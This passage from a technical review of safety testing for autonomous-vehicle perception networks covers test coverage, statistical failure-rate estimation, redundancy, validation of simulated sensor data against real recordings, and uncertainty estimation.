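The average distance over all pairs of tests can mislead as a measure of how well the tests are spread out. In a large set of tests that vary only one parameter, the average is 0.5 if half the tests are at 0 and half at 1, but only 0.33 if they are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, which is a much better spread. It is more useful to measure the distance from each test to its nearest neighbour, which reveals near-duplicates, and the distance from the point farthest from any test to its nearest test, which shows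 the size of the largest gap.

Nabhan, Schoenauer and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing coverage of simulated driving scenarios for the autonomous vehicle*, used distance to spread out the failures they found. Their simulated car followed another vehicle that repeatedly sped up and slowed down. A full grid with seven parameters would have needed 3,865,224 scenarios, or about 37 years at five minutes each. They instead fitted a quick statistical model to fewer than 100 scenarios and repeated three steps:

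1. Search the quick model for a predicted failure as far as possible from every known failure of the same kind.
2. Run that scenario to find out whether it really fails.
3. Add the result to the data and fit the quick model again.

The distance to the nearest known failure tends to shrink as the failures fill the space, and the search stops when this distance reaches a set value. The researchers tested the car's control software with perfect information about the vehicle ahead. With a perception network, a quick model could overlook isolated failures, as Bayesian optimisation can.

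The distance between tests also depends on the choice of parameters. Changing a parked car from red to blue may add as much distance as changing clear air to thick fog, although the fog affects the network much more. Two images that differ only by slight noise count as near-duplicates even when the network detects the pedestrian in one and misses them in the other.

### The gaps between tested points

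Testing one scenario in a cell shows that the whole cell is safe only if the result holds for the rest of the cell. Hoss and colleagues point out that it is generally unclear whether it does. Mori (2024) explains in *Defining Object Detection Requirements for Safe Automated Driving* that scenario-based testing needs one argument for interpolating between tested scenarios and another for extrapolating to new ones. In the earlier work by Mori and colleagues, a finer grid stopped improving the predictions after a certain point, so the interpolation argument may fail for neural networks.

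This is a strong objection to a grid with one test per cell. It is weaker against random tests within each cell, because estimating a failure rate doesn't require neighbouring scenarios to have similar results. But if isolated failures occupy 1 per cent of a cell, it takes about 300 random tests to have a 95 per cent chance of hitting one. With 1,000 cells that makes 300,000 tests, so a tester would have to reserve this many tests per cell for the cells that matter most.

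### The dispute over neuron coverage

Some researchers instead measure coverage inside the network. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. The idea comes from software testing, where a line of code that no test runs could contain a bug. Similarly, a neuron that no test activates could be part of behaviour that nobody has checked.

In *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Huang and colleagues propose four criteria inspired by modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a rule for testing safety-critical software. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition can change a decision on its own. If a car brakes only when an object is both a pedestrian and close, one test makes both conditions true, and two more each make a different condition false. In a network, neurons in one layer roughly correspond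 to the conditions and neurons in the next layer to the decisions. *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, an earlier paper from 2018, argues that such criteria capture causal relations within the network, and that all but one of the structural criteria existing at the time were special cases of them.

Li and Ma (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, were among the early critics of these criteria. Aghababaeyan et al. (2023), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, object that other researchers had validated the criteria largely on artificial inputs from adversarial methods, which are mostly unrealistic and test a network's robustness instead of its accuracy. They look at the diversity of the test inputs instead. In fuzzing experiments with Apollo by Pham and colleagues, activating more neurons did not lead to more missed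 obstacles, which also counts against neuron coverage.

Neuron coverage can also rise to nearly 100 per cent very quickly. If each image had an independent 10 per cent chance of activating any given neuron, 50 images would activate about 99.5 per cent of them, and all 50 could show an empty motorway. High neuron coverage is therefore poor evidence that a test set is varied enough, although low coverage is a useful warning that it is too narrow. Coverage of road conditions is a better guide, because a tester can see which conditions are missing and add them.

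### Measuring representativeness

The simplest way to check whether the scenarios are representative is to compare the distribution of one parameter at a time, such as speed, in the tests and on the road. This misses how the parameters combine. In real traffic, faster cars might keep longer gaps. A test set that pairs high speeds with short gaps and low speeds with long ones can match both distributions separately and still consist of scenarios that hardly ever happen.

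The Scenario Representativeness metric compares complete scenarios. De Gelder, Hof and colleagues developed it, along with a scenario generator, in *Scenario Parameter Generation Method and Scenario Representativeness Metric for Scenario-Based Assessment* (2022). They used data from 20 people driving a prescribed route, mostly motorway, for a total of 63 hours. The data contained 1,150 scenarios of a vehicle ahead slowing down and 289 of a vehicle cutting in.

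They described each braking scenario with 53 numbers: the initial speed of the vehicle ahead, its acceleration at 50 moments, the initial time gap and the duration. About a thousand examples are too few to estimate a distribution over that many numbers. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, combines them into a few new numbers that retain as much of the variation as possible. Four of these retained 90.4 per cent of it.

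The next step was kernel density estimation, which places a small bell-shaped curve on each observed scenario vᵢ and averages the curves:

f(v) = (1/N) × sum over all N scenarios of K(v − vᵢ)

K is the bell-shaped curve. To generate a new scenario, the software picks an observed one at random and adds a little Gaussian noise to its four numbers. If the curves are too narrow, it almost copies the data, and if they are too wide, it produces scenarios that don't occur in real traffic. De Gelder and colleagues set the width by checking how well the curves predicted scenarios left out of the calculation.

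To compare generated scenarios with real ones, they used the Wasserstein distance. If each set is pictured as a pile of earth, this is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves. For a single parameter and sets of equal size, the tester sorts both sets, pairs the values in order and averages the differences. If the real speeds are 60, 80 and 100 km/h and the generated ones are 70, 80 and 110 km/h, the distance is (10 + 0 + 10) / 3, or about 6.7 km/h.

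This distance alone would reward a generator for copying. De Gelder and colleagues therefore gave the generator 80 per cent of the recorded scenarios as training data and held back the other 20 per cent. If D(test) is the distance from the generated scenarios to the held-back ones and D(train) the distance to the training data, the metric is

SR = D(test) + β × (D(test) − D(train))

with β = 0.25, and lower values are better. Suppose two generators both have a D(test) of 0.8. One copies its training data, so its D(train) is close to 0 and its SR is 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 1.0. The other produces new variations and has a D(train) of 0.6, so its SR is 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.85.

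The results for the braking scenarios followed this pattern. Copying scored 0.967 and the generator 0.843, and the difference came from the penalty, since both were about equally far from the held-back data. For the cut-ins, which had only 231 training scenarios, a simple Gaussian distribution did almost as well as kernel density estimation.

To check the metric against a known distribution, the researchers treated their own generator as the real world and drew new training and test data from it. Copying still scored better on the plain distance D(test), but the generator scored better on the true distance. Including the penalty raised the metric's correlation with the true distance from 0.974 to as much as 0.992 for braking and from 0.824 to as much as 0.987 for cut-ins. This is good evidence for including a penalty, but weaker evidence for the exact value of 0.25, because the researchers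 don't know why that value works and the artificial world came from their own model.

A good score also doesn't mean that the dangerous scenarios are present. If nobody braked hard during the 63 hours, the generator is unlikely to produce hard braking, and comparing its output with the held-back data will not reveal the omission. The metric has no natural pass mark either, so it is mainly useful for comparing generators on the same data. Both case studies cover only vehicle movement. To include weather and sensor faults, a tester would have to add them as parameters and record how often they occur.

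### From test results to a failure rate

A varied test set can still provide an estimate for the road if the tester corrects for the proportions. Suppose fog is 1 per cent of driving but half of 2,000 tests. The network fails in 10 per cent of the fog tests and 0.1 per cent of the clear ones, which makes 100 failures in fog and one in clear weather. The raw failure rate is

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 5.05%

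and the rate weighted by real driving is

0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.2%

The raw rate is 25 times too high. The weighted calculation also shows that fog causes about half of the failures on the road, although only 1 per cent of driving takes place in fog.

Importance sampling extends this correction to any number of parameters. If f(x) is the probability density of scenario x in real driving and g(x) its density in the tests, then

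estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum over the failed tests of f(x) / g(x)

The ratio f/g is the test's weight. In the example, a fog test has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and a clear-weather test has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so the single failure in clear weather counts as much as 99 failures in fog. De Gelder and colleagues suggest using their estimated density for f.

The best mix of tests depends on what the tester wants to know. This table shows the standard errors for 2,000 tests of the same network:

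| Share of tests in fog | Error in the fog failure rate | Error in the overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, as on the road | 6.7 points | 0.10 points |
| 9% | 2.2 points | 0.08 points |
| 50% | 0.9 points | 0.10 points |

Running half the tests in fog greatly improves the estimate of the failure rate in fog, but it doesn't improve the estimate of the overall rate, because it leaves fewer tests for clear weather. The overall estimate is most precise when about 9 per cent of the tests are in fog.

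The weights also have to be correct. If fog is really 2 per cent of driving, the weighted rate rises from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. The tester should therefore repeat the calculation with the highest and lowest plausible shares of fog.

### When the weights become unstable

The estimate becomes unstable when the tests rarely include scenarios that are common on the road. Suppose the tester runs 1,998 of the 2,000 tests in fog. Each of the two clear tests then has a weight of 990. If both pass, which is very likely, the estimate is 0.1 per cent, half the true rate. If one fails, it jumps to about 50 per cent. With no clear tests, the estimate leaves out clear weather, and the tester can't detect the mistake from the results.

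A common check is the effective number of tests:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

For the even split between fog and clear weather, this gives an effective number of about 1,020, roughly half of the 2,000 tests. When there are several parameters, their weights multiply. If each of ten independent parameters contributes a factor of 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the effective number falls to about 11 per cent of the tests.

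This check can miss a problem with continuous errors. Suppose the real position error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, but the tester draws errors with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. Large errors are then much rarer in the tests than on the road, and their weights grow without limit as the errors get larger. The variance of the weights is infinite when the real standard deviation is at least √2 (about 1.41) times the one in the tests, and here it is 1.5 times. The effective number can still look high enough because no very large error has come up yet. It is safer to draw test errors from a distribution wider than the real one.

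Another safeguard is to draw a tenth of the tests from ordinary driving and the rest from the difficult conditions. If g is the density of this whole mixture, g is always at least a tenth of f, so no weight can exceed 10.

Results from adaptive stress testing or an evolutionary search usually can't be weighted this way, because each test depends on earlier results and nobody knows g. A tester can instead use the search to find dangerous conditions, choose a fixed g that favours them, and run a new set of tests.

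### No failures in 3,000 tests

If the network passes every test, the estimated failure rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. With a true rate of p, the chance of passing n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−n × p)

If a network has probability p of failing each test, its chance of passing n independent tests without a failure falls to 5 per cent when n × p is about 3. A network that passes all n tests therefore has a failure rate below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 tests, this limit is 0.1 per cent. With one failure in 3,000 tests, it rises to about 0.16 per cent. For 99.99 per cent confidence with no failures, the limit is about 9.2/n.

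Passing 3,000 tests drawn evenly from a parameter space puts a limit on the failure rate only over that space. The limit applies to driving in general only if the tests come from the same distribution as real driving.

The tests also have to be independent, and near-duplicates are not. Suppose the 3,000 tests are images from 30 drives, with 100 images from each. If ρ is the correlation between failures in two images from the same drive, the set is worth roughly

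3,000 / (1 + 99 × ρ)

independent tests. With ρ = 0.5, that is 59 tests and the limit is 5 per cent. With ρ = 1, it is 30 tests and the limit is 10 per cent, a hundred times the figure for independent tests. A clean run contains no failures from which to estimate ρ, so the cautious choice is to count drives instead of images. Generated scenarios need the same caution, since 3,000 versions of one street are still only one street.

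In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) assume that images are highly correlated if the car has moved less than 1 m between them and largely independent after 10 m. That may be reasonable for changes in the surroundings, but it is too optimistic for mud on a lens or a misaligned sensor, which can affect an entire drive.

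### Redundant networks and test mileage

Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much testing would directly show that a perception system is safer than human drivers. German traffic in 2019 had about one death per 250 million km. They multiplied this distance by 3 for the rule of three, by 10 for a car ten times as safe, and by 2 because only half of the permitted risk is allotted to perception, which gives 15 billion km. At one image every 10 m, that is 1.5 trillion images, which would cost about €1.2 trillion to label, a third of Germany's economic output that year. The factors of 10 and 2 are assumptions, but this estimate is their most favourable case.

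Redundancy seems to reduce the amount of testing needed. Suppose a car has two networks and misses a pedestrian only if both fail. If their failures are independent and the permitted failure rate for the car is one in a million, each network needs a failure rate of only one in a thousand. Testing the networks separately takes about 3,700 tests each, or 7,400 in total, compared with 3 million for the whole system. In Gottschalk and colleagues' most favourable case, two independent networks would cut the number of images needed by a factor of 28,712, to about 52 million.

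Even a slight correlation removes most of this saving. If each network fails with probability p and the correlation between their failures is ρ, both fail with a probability of about

ρ × p + p²

With p = 0.001 and ρ = 0.01, the probability is 11 in a million instead of one in a million. In the full calculation, a correlation of 0.01 reduces the saving from a factor of 28,712 to about 40.

Shared weather alone can produce a larger correlation than that. Suppose two networks each fail in 10 per cent of cases in fog and 0.1 per cent in clear weather, and their failures are independent within each kind of weather. Over all driving, they fail together about 25 times as often as independence would predict, and the correlation is about 0.05. Testing fog and clear weather separately removes this part of the correlation, but not the part caused by weaknesses that both networks have learned.

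Gottschalk and colleagues measured that second part with small networks that classify images of handwritten letters or simple photographs. They trained pairs of networks and calculated the correlation between their mistakes:

| Differences between the two networks | Letters | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Same data, design and method of setting initial weights | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Different design and initial weights | 0.71 | 0.74 |
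| Different training data as well | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Changing the networks' design made almost no difference, and even separate training data left a strong correlation. When five networks each viewed three-dimensional digits from a different angle, the average correlation was 0.24, which would reduce the number of tests by a factor of four at most. Training networks to make different mistakes lowered the correlation further, but at the strongest setting made most of them much less accurate.

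These were toy tasks. Cameras, lidar and radar differ far more than two views of a digit, so their failures may be less correlated, but a manufacturer would have to prove it. Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving the correlation is low enough takes about as many tests as testing the whole system directly. The argument also applies only to networks that can each detect a pedestrian separately. A network that merges camera and lidar data before detecting objects, as BEVFusion does, has to be tested as one system.

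Redundancy also increases false alarms. If two networks each report a ghost pedestrian in 1 per cent of images, independently of each other, a car that brakes when either network reports one will brake for a ghost in almost 2 per cent of images. Requiring both networks to agree would nearly eliminate these false alarms, but the car would then miss every pedestrian that either network misses.

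## Checking simulated sensor data against real sensor data

A failure rate from simulated tests, however carefully weighted, applies to the road only if the network responds to simulated sensor data as it would to real data. If a detector misses a pedestrian in simulated fog but would find the same person in real fog of the same density, engineers will waste time trying to fix the detector when the fault is in the simulator. A detector can also pass a test it should have failed, because it finds the pedestrian in simulated fog but would miss them in real fog. Testers have to check for both errors, whether the data come from a corrupted recording, a conventional simulator or a learned generator.

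### Looking real and causing the same errors

Developers usually judge simulated images by comparing them with real ones. The simplest measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), compares two images pixel by pixel. LPIPS compares features that a neural network extracts from the two images. FID compares the features of two sets of images, so it needs no matching pairs.

A test depends on the detector making the same mistakes on simulated images as on real ones, and a good score on any of these measures does not guarantee that. The pedestrian at 40 m in the earlier example covers about 830 of the camera's 1.44 million pixels, or 0.06 per cent. A simulator could smear that person into the background and barely change the PSNR. If it gave the buildings the wrong texture, the PSNR would be poor, but the detector might still find and miss the same pedestrians as in the real images.

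The two kinds of measure can disagree. *SaLF* (2025) presents a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. Its standard version did worse than an older simulator, UniSim, on LPIPS and on lidar distances (a median error of 14 cm against 10 cm). But on 187 motorway sequences, a detector's outputs on real and simulated data agreed more closely for SaLF than for UniSim, with an average precision of 0.78 against 0.74. The LPIPS and lidar figures come from a different set of recordings, so this comparison is uncontrolled and only suggestive.

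Image measures are still useful as a warning. Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, found that a detector tended to respond differently to real and simulated images in scenes with poor LPIPS and FID scores. A tester can calculate FID even for viewpoints that no real camera recorded.

### A validation procedure

1. Record real scenes with the car's own sensors, in the conditions the simulator is supposed to reproduce, and label them. Don't use these recordings to tune the simulator.
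2. Recreate each scene with the same road, objects, sensor positions, light and weather. To check synthetic fog, record the same place in clear air and in fog, measure the visibility, and add that much fog to the clear recording. Parked cars and dummies are the best targets, because they can stay in the same positions for both recordings.
3. Run the same network, confidence threshold and tracker on both versions.
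4. For each real object, note whether the network found it in both versions, in one or in neither. Compare the position errors and false alarms as well.
5. Repeat some of the real runs to find out how much they differ from each other. The researchers in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) repeated every perception test five times from the same starting position. If two real runs agree on only 95 per cent of objects, the tester can't expect a simulator to do better.
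6. Check the geometry separately. As *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) points out, disagreement between detections on real and reconstructed scenes combines two errors, objects in slightly wrong places and objects with the wrong appearance.
7. Repeat the comparison with several networks, and check whether the simulated data rank them in the same order as the real data.

The comparison has to be object by object because equal scores can hide different errors. Suppose a network misses 100 of 1,000 pedestrians in the real recordings, and also misses 100 in each of two simulators:

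| | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed in both real and simulated data | 60 | 10 |
| Missed only in real data | 40 | 90 |
| Missed only in simulated data | 40 | 90 |
| Found in both | 860 | 810 |

The network's recall is 90 per cent on the real data and on the data from both simulators. Simulator A reproduces 60 per cent of the real misses, but simulator B reproduces only 10 per cent, the rate expected by chance. Simulator B's results nevertheless match the real ones for 820 of the 1,000 pedestrians, because most pedestrians are easy to detect. The share of real misses reproduced is therefore more informative than overall agreement.

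Lindström and colleagues use a single score called detection agreement, which is the average of two nuScenes detection scores. One treats the detections on real images as the true boxes, and the other treats the detections on simulated images as the true boxes. A mistake the detector makes on both versions of an image counts as agreement, as it should. Easy objects can dominate this score too, so it doesn't replace the count of misses.

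In a closed-loop test, errors in the simulated sensor data and errors in the traffic and vehicle models both affect the result. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) describes a way to separate the two. The researchers replayed 50 clips of a car following another vehicle or reacting to one cutting in. They first gave the planner perception results from the real drive, then repeated the runs with simulated sensor data and the car's own perception software. Both sets of runs use the same traffic and vehicle models, so any additional drift from the real path in the second set comes mainly from the simulated sensor data and the network's response to it.

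### S2R-Bench

For *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected real sensor errors to compare with synthetic ones. They drove about 700 km in Beijing in the winter of 2023–24 with a camera, an 80-beam lidar and two imaging radars, which measure height as well as distance, direction and speed. The dataset has 10,117 labelled frames in 151 sequences of about 20 seconds. It covers light and moderate snow, fog, strong light, tunnels (which disturb the density of lidar points), bumps that misalign the camera and lidar, and mist or dust that blurs the image.

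Four existing corruption toolkits (MultiCorrupt, Robo3D, RoboDepth and the one behind KITTI-C) generated the synthetic versions from sequences recorded in normal conditions. The networks tested were PointPillars on lidar or radar, SMOKE on camera images, and Focals Conv on camera images combined with lidar or radar.

The table gives the average precision for cars, in per cent, for PointPillars with lidar and SMOKE with the camera. Both networks were trained only on clean data. The simulated columns show the range across the three toolkits suited to each sensor.

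| Condition | Lidar, real | Lidar, simulated | Camera, real | Camera, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light snow | 54 | 15–33 | 25 | 22–31 |
| Moderate snow | 58 | 19–33 | 9 | 15–22 |
| Fog | 38 | 24 | 8 | 23–31 |
| Strong light | 31 | 25–33 | 22 | 16–31 |
| Misalignment | 40 | 4–7 | 16 | 39 |
| Tunnel | 67 | 33–34 | – | – |
| Blur | – | – | 15 | 23–30 |

Wang and colleagues call a simulation good if its score is within 30 per cent of the score for real data. Only 3 of the 18 lidar comparisons and 4 of the 18 camera comparisons in the table meet that standard, all of them in strong light or light snow.

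The simulated errors appear too harsh for lidar in snow and much too mild for the camera in fog, but the real and simulated tests used different scenes, which were probably not equally difficult. A lidar score of 33.2 recurs for several corruptions that seem to have left the points unchanged, so it is probably the score on the unaltered sequences. The same detector scored 54 to 58 in real snow. Snow is unlikely to have helped it, so the snowy scenes were probably easier. Fog hardly affects radar, but PointPillars scored only 9 in real fog with one of the radars, compared with 33 and 44 in real snow, so the foggy scenes were probably hard for other reasons.

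The misalignment row has a different problem, because the toolkits shift and rotate the lidar points but leave the labels where they were. A lidar detector can therefore find a car at its new position and still be scored as missing it. In the real recordings, people labelled the lidar points directly, so the boxes moved with the points. The simulated camera score of 39 is probably the score on unaltered images.

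Comparing two detectors on the same data avoids much of this difficulty. In real light snow, PointPillars with lidar scored 54, while Focals Conv, which adds the camera, scored 44. In light snow simulated with each of the three toolkits, Focals Conv scored higher, by less than 3 points. A tester relying on the simulations would have chosen the detector that did worse in real light snow. In moderate snow, the real and simulated rankings agreed. Some of the published figures repeat or appear to be in the wrong column, so small differences mean little.

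How closely simulated and real results agree also depends on the network's training. After training on the real bad conditions, SMOKE scored 22 in real fog and 19 to 20 in simulated fog. The table's scores were much further apart, at 8 in real fog and 23 to 31 in simulated fog. Testers who validate a simulator with one version of a network should therefore check the simulator again after the network is retrained.

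### Ranking networks in real and synthetic weather

Other datasets include data recorded in real bad weather. K-Radar has imaging-radar data from various weather conditions. ACDC has camera images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow, along with images of the same places in normal conditions.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, used ACDC to check how synthetic corruptions rank networks. The networks assign a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel, and all were trained on the Cityscapes street images. The researchers tested each network on ACDC and on Cityscapes images with 15 synthetic corruptions at the middle severity, then calculated how closely the two sets of scores correlated across the networks.

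| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable way to compare networks. That is reasonable for the average and for snow, but not for fog. Scores on synthetic snow explain 75 per cent of the variation between networks in real snow (the squared correlation), while scores on synthetic fog explain only 12 per cent of the variation in real fog. Pictures of frost laid over the image predicted the results in real fog better than synthetic fog did. The brightness corruption predicted the results at night poorly, which is less surprising because it makes images lighter.

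Even a perfect correlation between synthetic and real scores would not validate a pass mark. If every network scored 20 points lower in real snow than in synthetic snow, the synthetic test would rank the networks correctly, but a network could pass it and fail the real test.

### Scenes reconstructed from recordings

Many newer simulators build their scenes from recorded drives. Some use a neural radiance field (NeRF), a neural network that learns the colour and density of each point in a scene. Others use Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as many small, semi-transparent blobs. With either method, software adjusts the scene until its rendered images match the recording, and can then render it from new viewpoints. Along the recorded route, a tester can compare each rendered image with a real one.

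Lindström and colleagues did this for 111 nuScenes scenes with NeuRAD, a NeRF-based simulator. They held back some of the real images from the reconstruction and compared three camera detectors on those images and their rendered versions:

| Detector | mAP, real | mAP, rendered | Share lost | Detection agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | 32.2 | 13.5 | 58% | 46 |
| PETR | 38.6 | 20.2 | 48% | 55 |
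| BEVFormer | 38.4 | 29.1 | 24% | 77 |

PETR and BEVFormer have almost the same mAP on real images but are 9 points apart on rendered ones. A tester who used only the rendered images would wrongly conclude that PETR finds far fewer objects than BEVFormer. Agreement between real and rendered data also fell with distance, so a simulator that is good enough for tests at 10 m may not be at 40 m.

Training the detectors further on some rendered images narrowed the gap. The mAP of FCOS3D on rendered images rose from 13.5 to 23.5, while its mAP on real images fell by 1 point. This makes the simulator more useful only if the car also uses the retrained network, because otherwise the tester has validated a different network from the one in the car.

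If the car brakes or swerves in a closed-loop test, the simulator has to render views that no camera recorded. For a version of BEVFormer trained on images made to imitate rendered ones, agreement fell from 77 on the original path to 68 after a sideways shift of 1 m and 60 after 2 m. Rendering errors may not explain all of that drop, since a detector's output could also change if a real camera moved 2 m.

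*Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction* (2026) avoids this uncertainty by using a second real camera. The researchers reconstructed scenes from the front camera alone, rendered the view from the front-left camera, and compared a detector's output on the rendered images and that camera's real images. Average precision was 0.56 with ordinary Gaussian splatting and 0.785 with their method, which uses a generative network to repair rendered views. Recall was still only 0.61, so a detector could respond quite differently to even the best rendered images than to real ones.

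Good agreement on cars is also weak evidence of good agreement on pedestrians. NeuRAD treats every road user as a rigid object, so it can't reproduce the leg movements of a person walking. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes reconstructed scenes as faithful within the area the cameras recorded, but says natural pedestrian motion is difficult for such simulators to capture. Testers should report agreement for pedestrians separately.

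### Agreement between simulators

When there is no real recording to compare with, a tester can check whether a failure also occurs in other simulators. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Testing*, built this check into their search for failures. They tested a network that steers a car from camera images, using the simulators BeamNG, Donkey and Udacity. The search ran each road in two simulators at once and favoured roads where the car strayed far from its lane in both. They then ran a sample of the failures five times in the third simulator and counted a failure as valid only if the car left its lane every time.

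On average, 70 per cent of the failures were valid, compared with 65 per cent for an earlier method that searches two simulators separately and then combines the results. For searches in a single simulator, 47 per cent were valid, but those failures had to recur in both of the other simulators to count as valid. The choice of simulators mattered more than the method. Pairing BeamNG with Donkey raised the share of valid failures to 99 per cent, while pairing it with Udacity gave only 55 per cent.

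Searching with two simulators together mainly reduced the number of invalid failures. Searching in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair. The joint searches also took longer to find their first valid failure, using 35 to 56 per cent of the six-hour budget, compared with 22 to 26 per cent for a single simulator. Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from a road's shape whether BeamNG and Donkey would disagree, so that the search could skip such roads. The classifier was right 83 per cent of the time, but it sped up the search so little that the difference could be due to chance.

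Some disagreements had little to do with sensor data. For example, the car in Udacity could not steer as sharply as in the other two simulators. A tester interested in perception can avoid this by running the network on images of the same positions in each simulator, without letting it steer the car.

Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence than agreement with real data. If all three simulators leave out glare, tests in them will not reveal a failure that glare causes. Requiring the simulators to agree can also discard a real failure that only the most realistic one reproduces. The study covered one steering network on empty roads, so its percentages may not apply to a detector in traffic.

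### Failures that simulation adds and failures it hides

Artefacts in rendered images can make a network look worse than it is. *DecoupleGS* (2026) tested UniAD, a network that plans a path directly from camera images, on real and simulated images of the same drives. With real images, the planned path was on average 0.76 m from the reference path. With images from four simulators, the average distance was 0.82, 0.94, 1.02 and 1.15 m, and the shortest time to a potential collision also fell in every case. Better rendering can reduce the problem. *Cam2Sim* (2026) rebuilt a real urban drive in CARLA and found that a driving network behaved more like it had on the road when it was given images rendered with Gaussian splatting instead of CARLA's standard images.

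Simulation can also hide failures, especially by leaving out errors that last or that affect several sensors at once. Wang and colleagues note that existing benchmarks do not reproduce the way real snow can freeze on the lens or cover other cars. Lindström and colleagues left out scenes at night and in heavy rain because neural renderers for driving could not yet reproduce lens flare and water spray. They therefore did not measure the gap between simulated and real data in two of the conditions that worry testers most.

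To find error correlations missing from the simulated data, the tester should compare how long detection gaps last in real and simulated data, and how often two sensors miss the same object. Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss 20 per cent of pedestrians in fog in both datasets. If both miss the same pedestrian in 12 per cent of real cases but only 4 per cent of simulated ones, the simulator generates their errors independently, and the test understates joint misses by a factor of three.

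Simulated failures are easier to check than simulated passes because there are fewer of them. A tester can recreate the important failures with a real car, as Tian and colleagues did, and can recreate a random sample of the passes. If all 60 tests in a sample pass again with real sensors, then by the rule of three, fewer than 5 per cent of the simulated passes would fail with real sensors, with 95 per cent confidence. That limit is high for a safety test, and it covers only conditions the simulator can reproduce. The tester needs real recordings for ice on the lens, spray and lens flare.

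## Testing whether the network knows when it is unsure

When a perception network is wrong, the danger depends partly on how much uncertainty it outputs. Suppose it estimates that a pedestrian is 44 m away when the true distance is 40 m. If it outputs a standard deviation of 2 m, a planner that allows for two standard deviations will prepare to stop for someone at 40 m. If it outputs 0.2 m, the planner will prepare to stop for someone at 43.6 m and may brake 3.6 m too late.

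The same applies to whether an object exists. If the network detects a pedestrian who isn't there with a confidence of 0.3, the car can slow gently until the next few images show whether the pedestrian is real. At 0.95, the car brakes hard, because the planner can't distinguish the false detection from a real pedestrian unless another sensor contradicts it. Testers who corrupt sensor data should therefore check both how far the accuracy falls and whether the stated uncertainty rises to match.

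### Four ways to estimate uncertainty

| Method | What it captures | Cost while driving |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted variance | Mainly aleatoric uncertainty (noise) | One run of the network, with a few extra outputs |
| Ensemble | Mainly epistemic uncertainty (gaps in learning) | One run for each network |
| Dropout sampling | Mainly epistemic uncertainty | One run for each sample |
| Conformal prediction | The size of past errors, whatever their source | Almost none, but needs labelled data beforehand |

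The division is approximate, and many recent methods combine both kinds, as Sicking, Akila and colleagues explain in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (2022).

To predict a variance, the network outputs a value σ² next to each coordinate of the box. Nobody can label the correct variance, so engineers train the network with a loss function that rewards an honest one:

loss = e² / (2σ²) + ½ × ln(σ²)

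Here e is the error in the coordinate. If the error is 1 m, a stated σ of 0.2 m gives a loss of 10.9, a σ of 1 m gives 0.5, and a σ of 5 m gives 1.6. The loss is lowest when σ equals the error. The network can't calculate its own error, so it learns how large errors usually are for similar inputs. This works for distant or half-hidden objects, which are common in training data. In a type of fog that the training data lack, the network has to extrapolate the variance just as much as the position.

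An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones, so the spread of their outputs measures epistemic uncertainty. Dropout sampling, which Kendall and Gal used, runs a single network repeatedly and gives a similar spread. With six runs per image and 12 images a second, either method needs 72 runs a second for one camera.

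In detection, the software must also decide which boxes from different runs belong to the same object. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on nuScenes with a camera detector whose normal mAP was 38.3. The mAP fell to 36.9 with six dropout runs and to 33.2 with an ensemble of six, and the stated confidences were slightly less accurate than those of the single detector. Using twelve runs didn't help. The researchers blame the grouping step, which merged traffic cones and barriers that stood close together. The results are therefore stronger evidence of a problem in crowded scenes than of a problem with ensembles in general.

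Conformal prediction treats the network as a sealed box and measures how wrong it has been:

1. Run the detector on n labelled objects that it has not trained on, and record the position error for each.
2. Choose α, the share of objects that may fall outside the margin.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest, and take the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. This is the margin.

With 99 objects and α = 0.1, the margin is the 90th smallest error. If that is 0.8 m, the true position of a new object will lie within 0.8 m of the predicted position with a probability of at least 90 per cent. The guarantee holds for any network and any distribution of errors.

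A fixed margin is too wide for easy objects and too narrow for hard ones. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti et al., 2026) therefore divides each error by the predicted σ before sorting, then multiplies the margin by the σ of each new box. On KITTI, this raised the average IoU between the widened boxes and the true ones from 75 to 80 per cent, but lowered the share of objects fully inside their widened boxes from 75 to 72 per cent.

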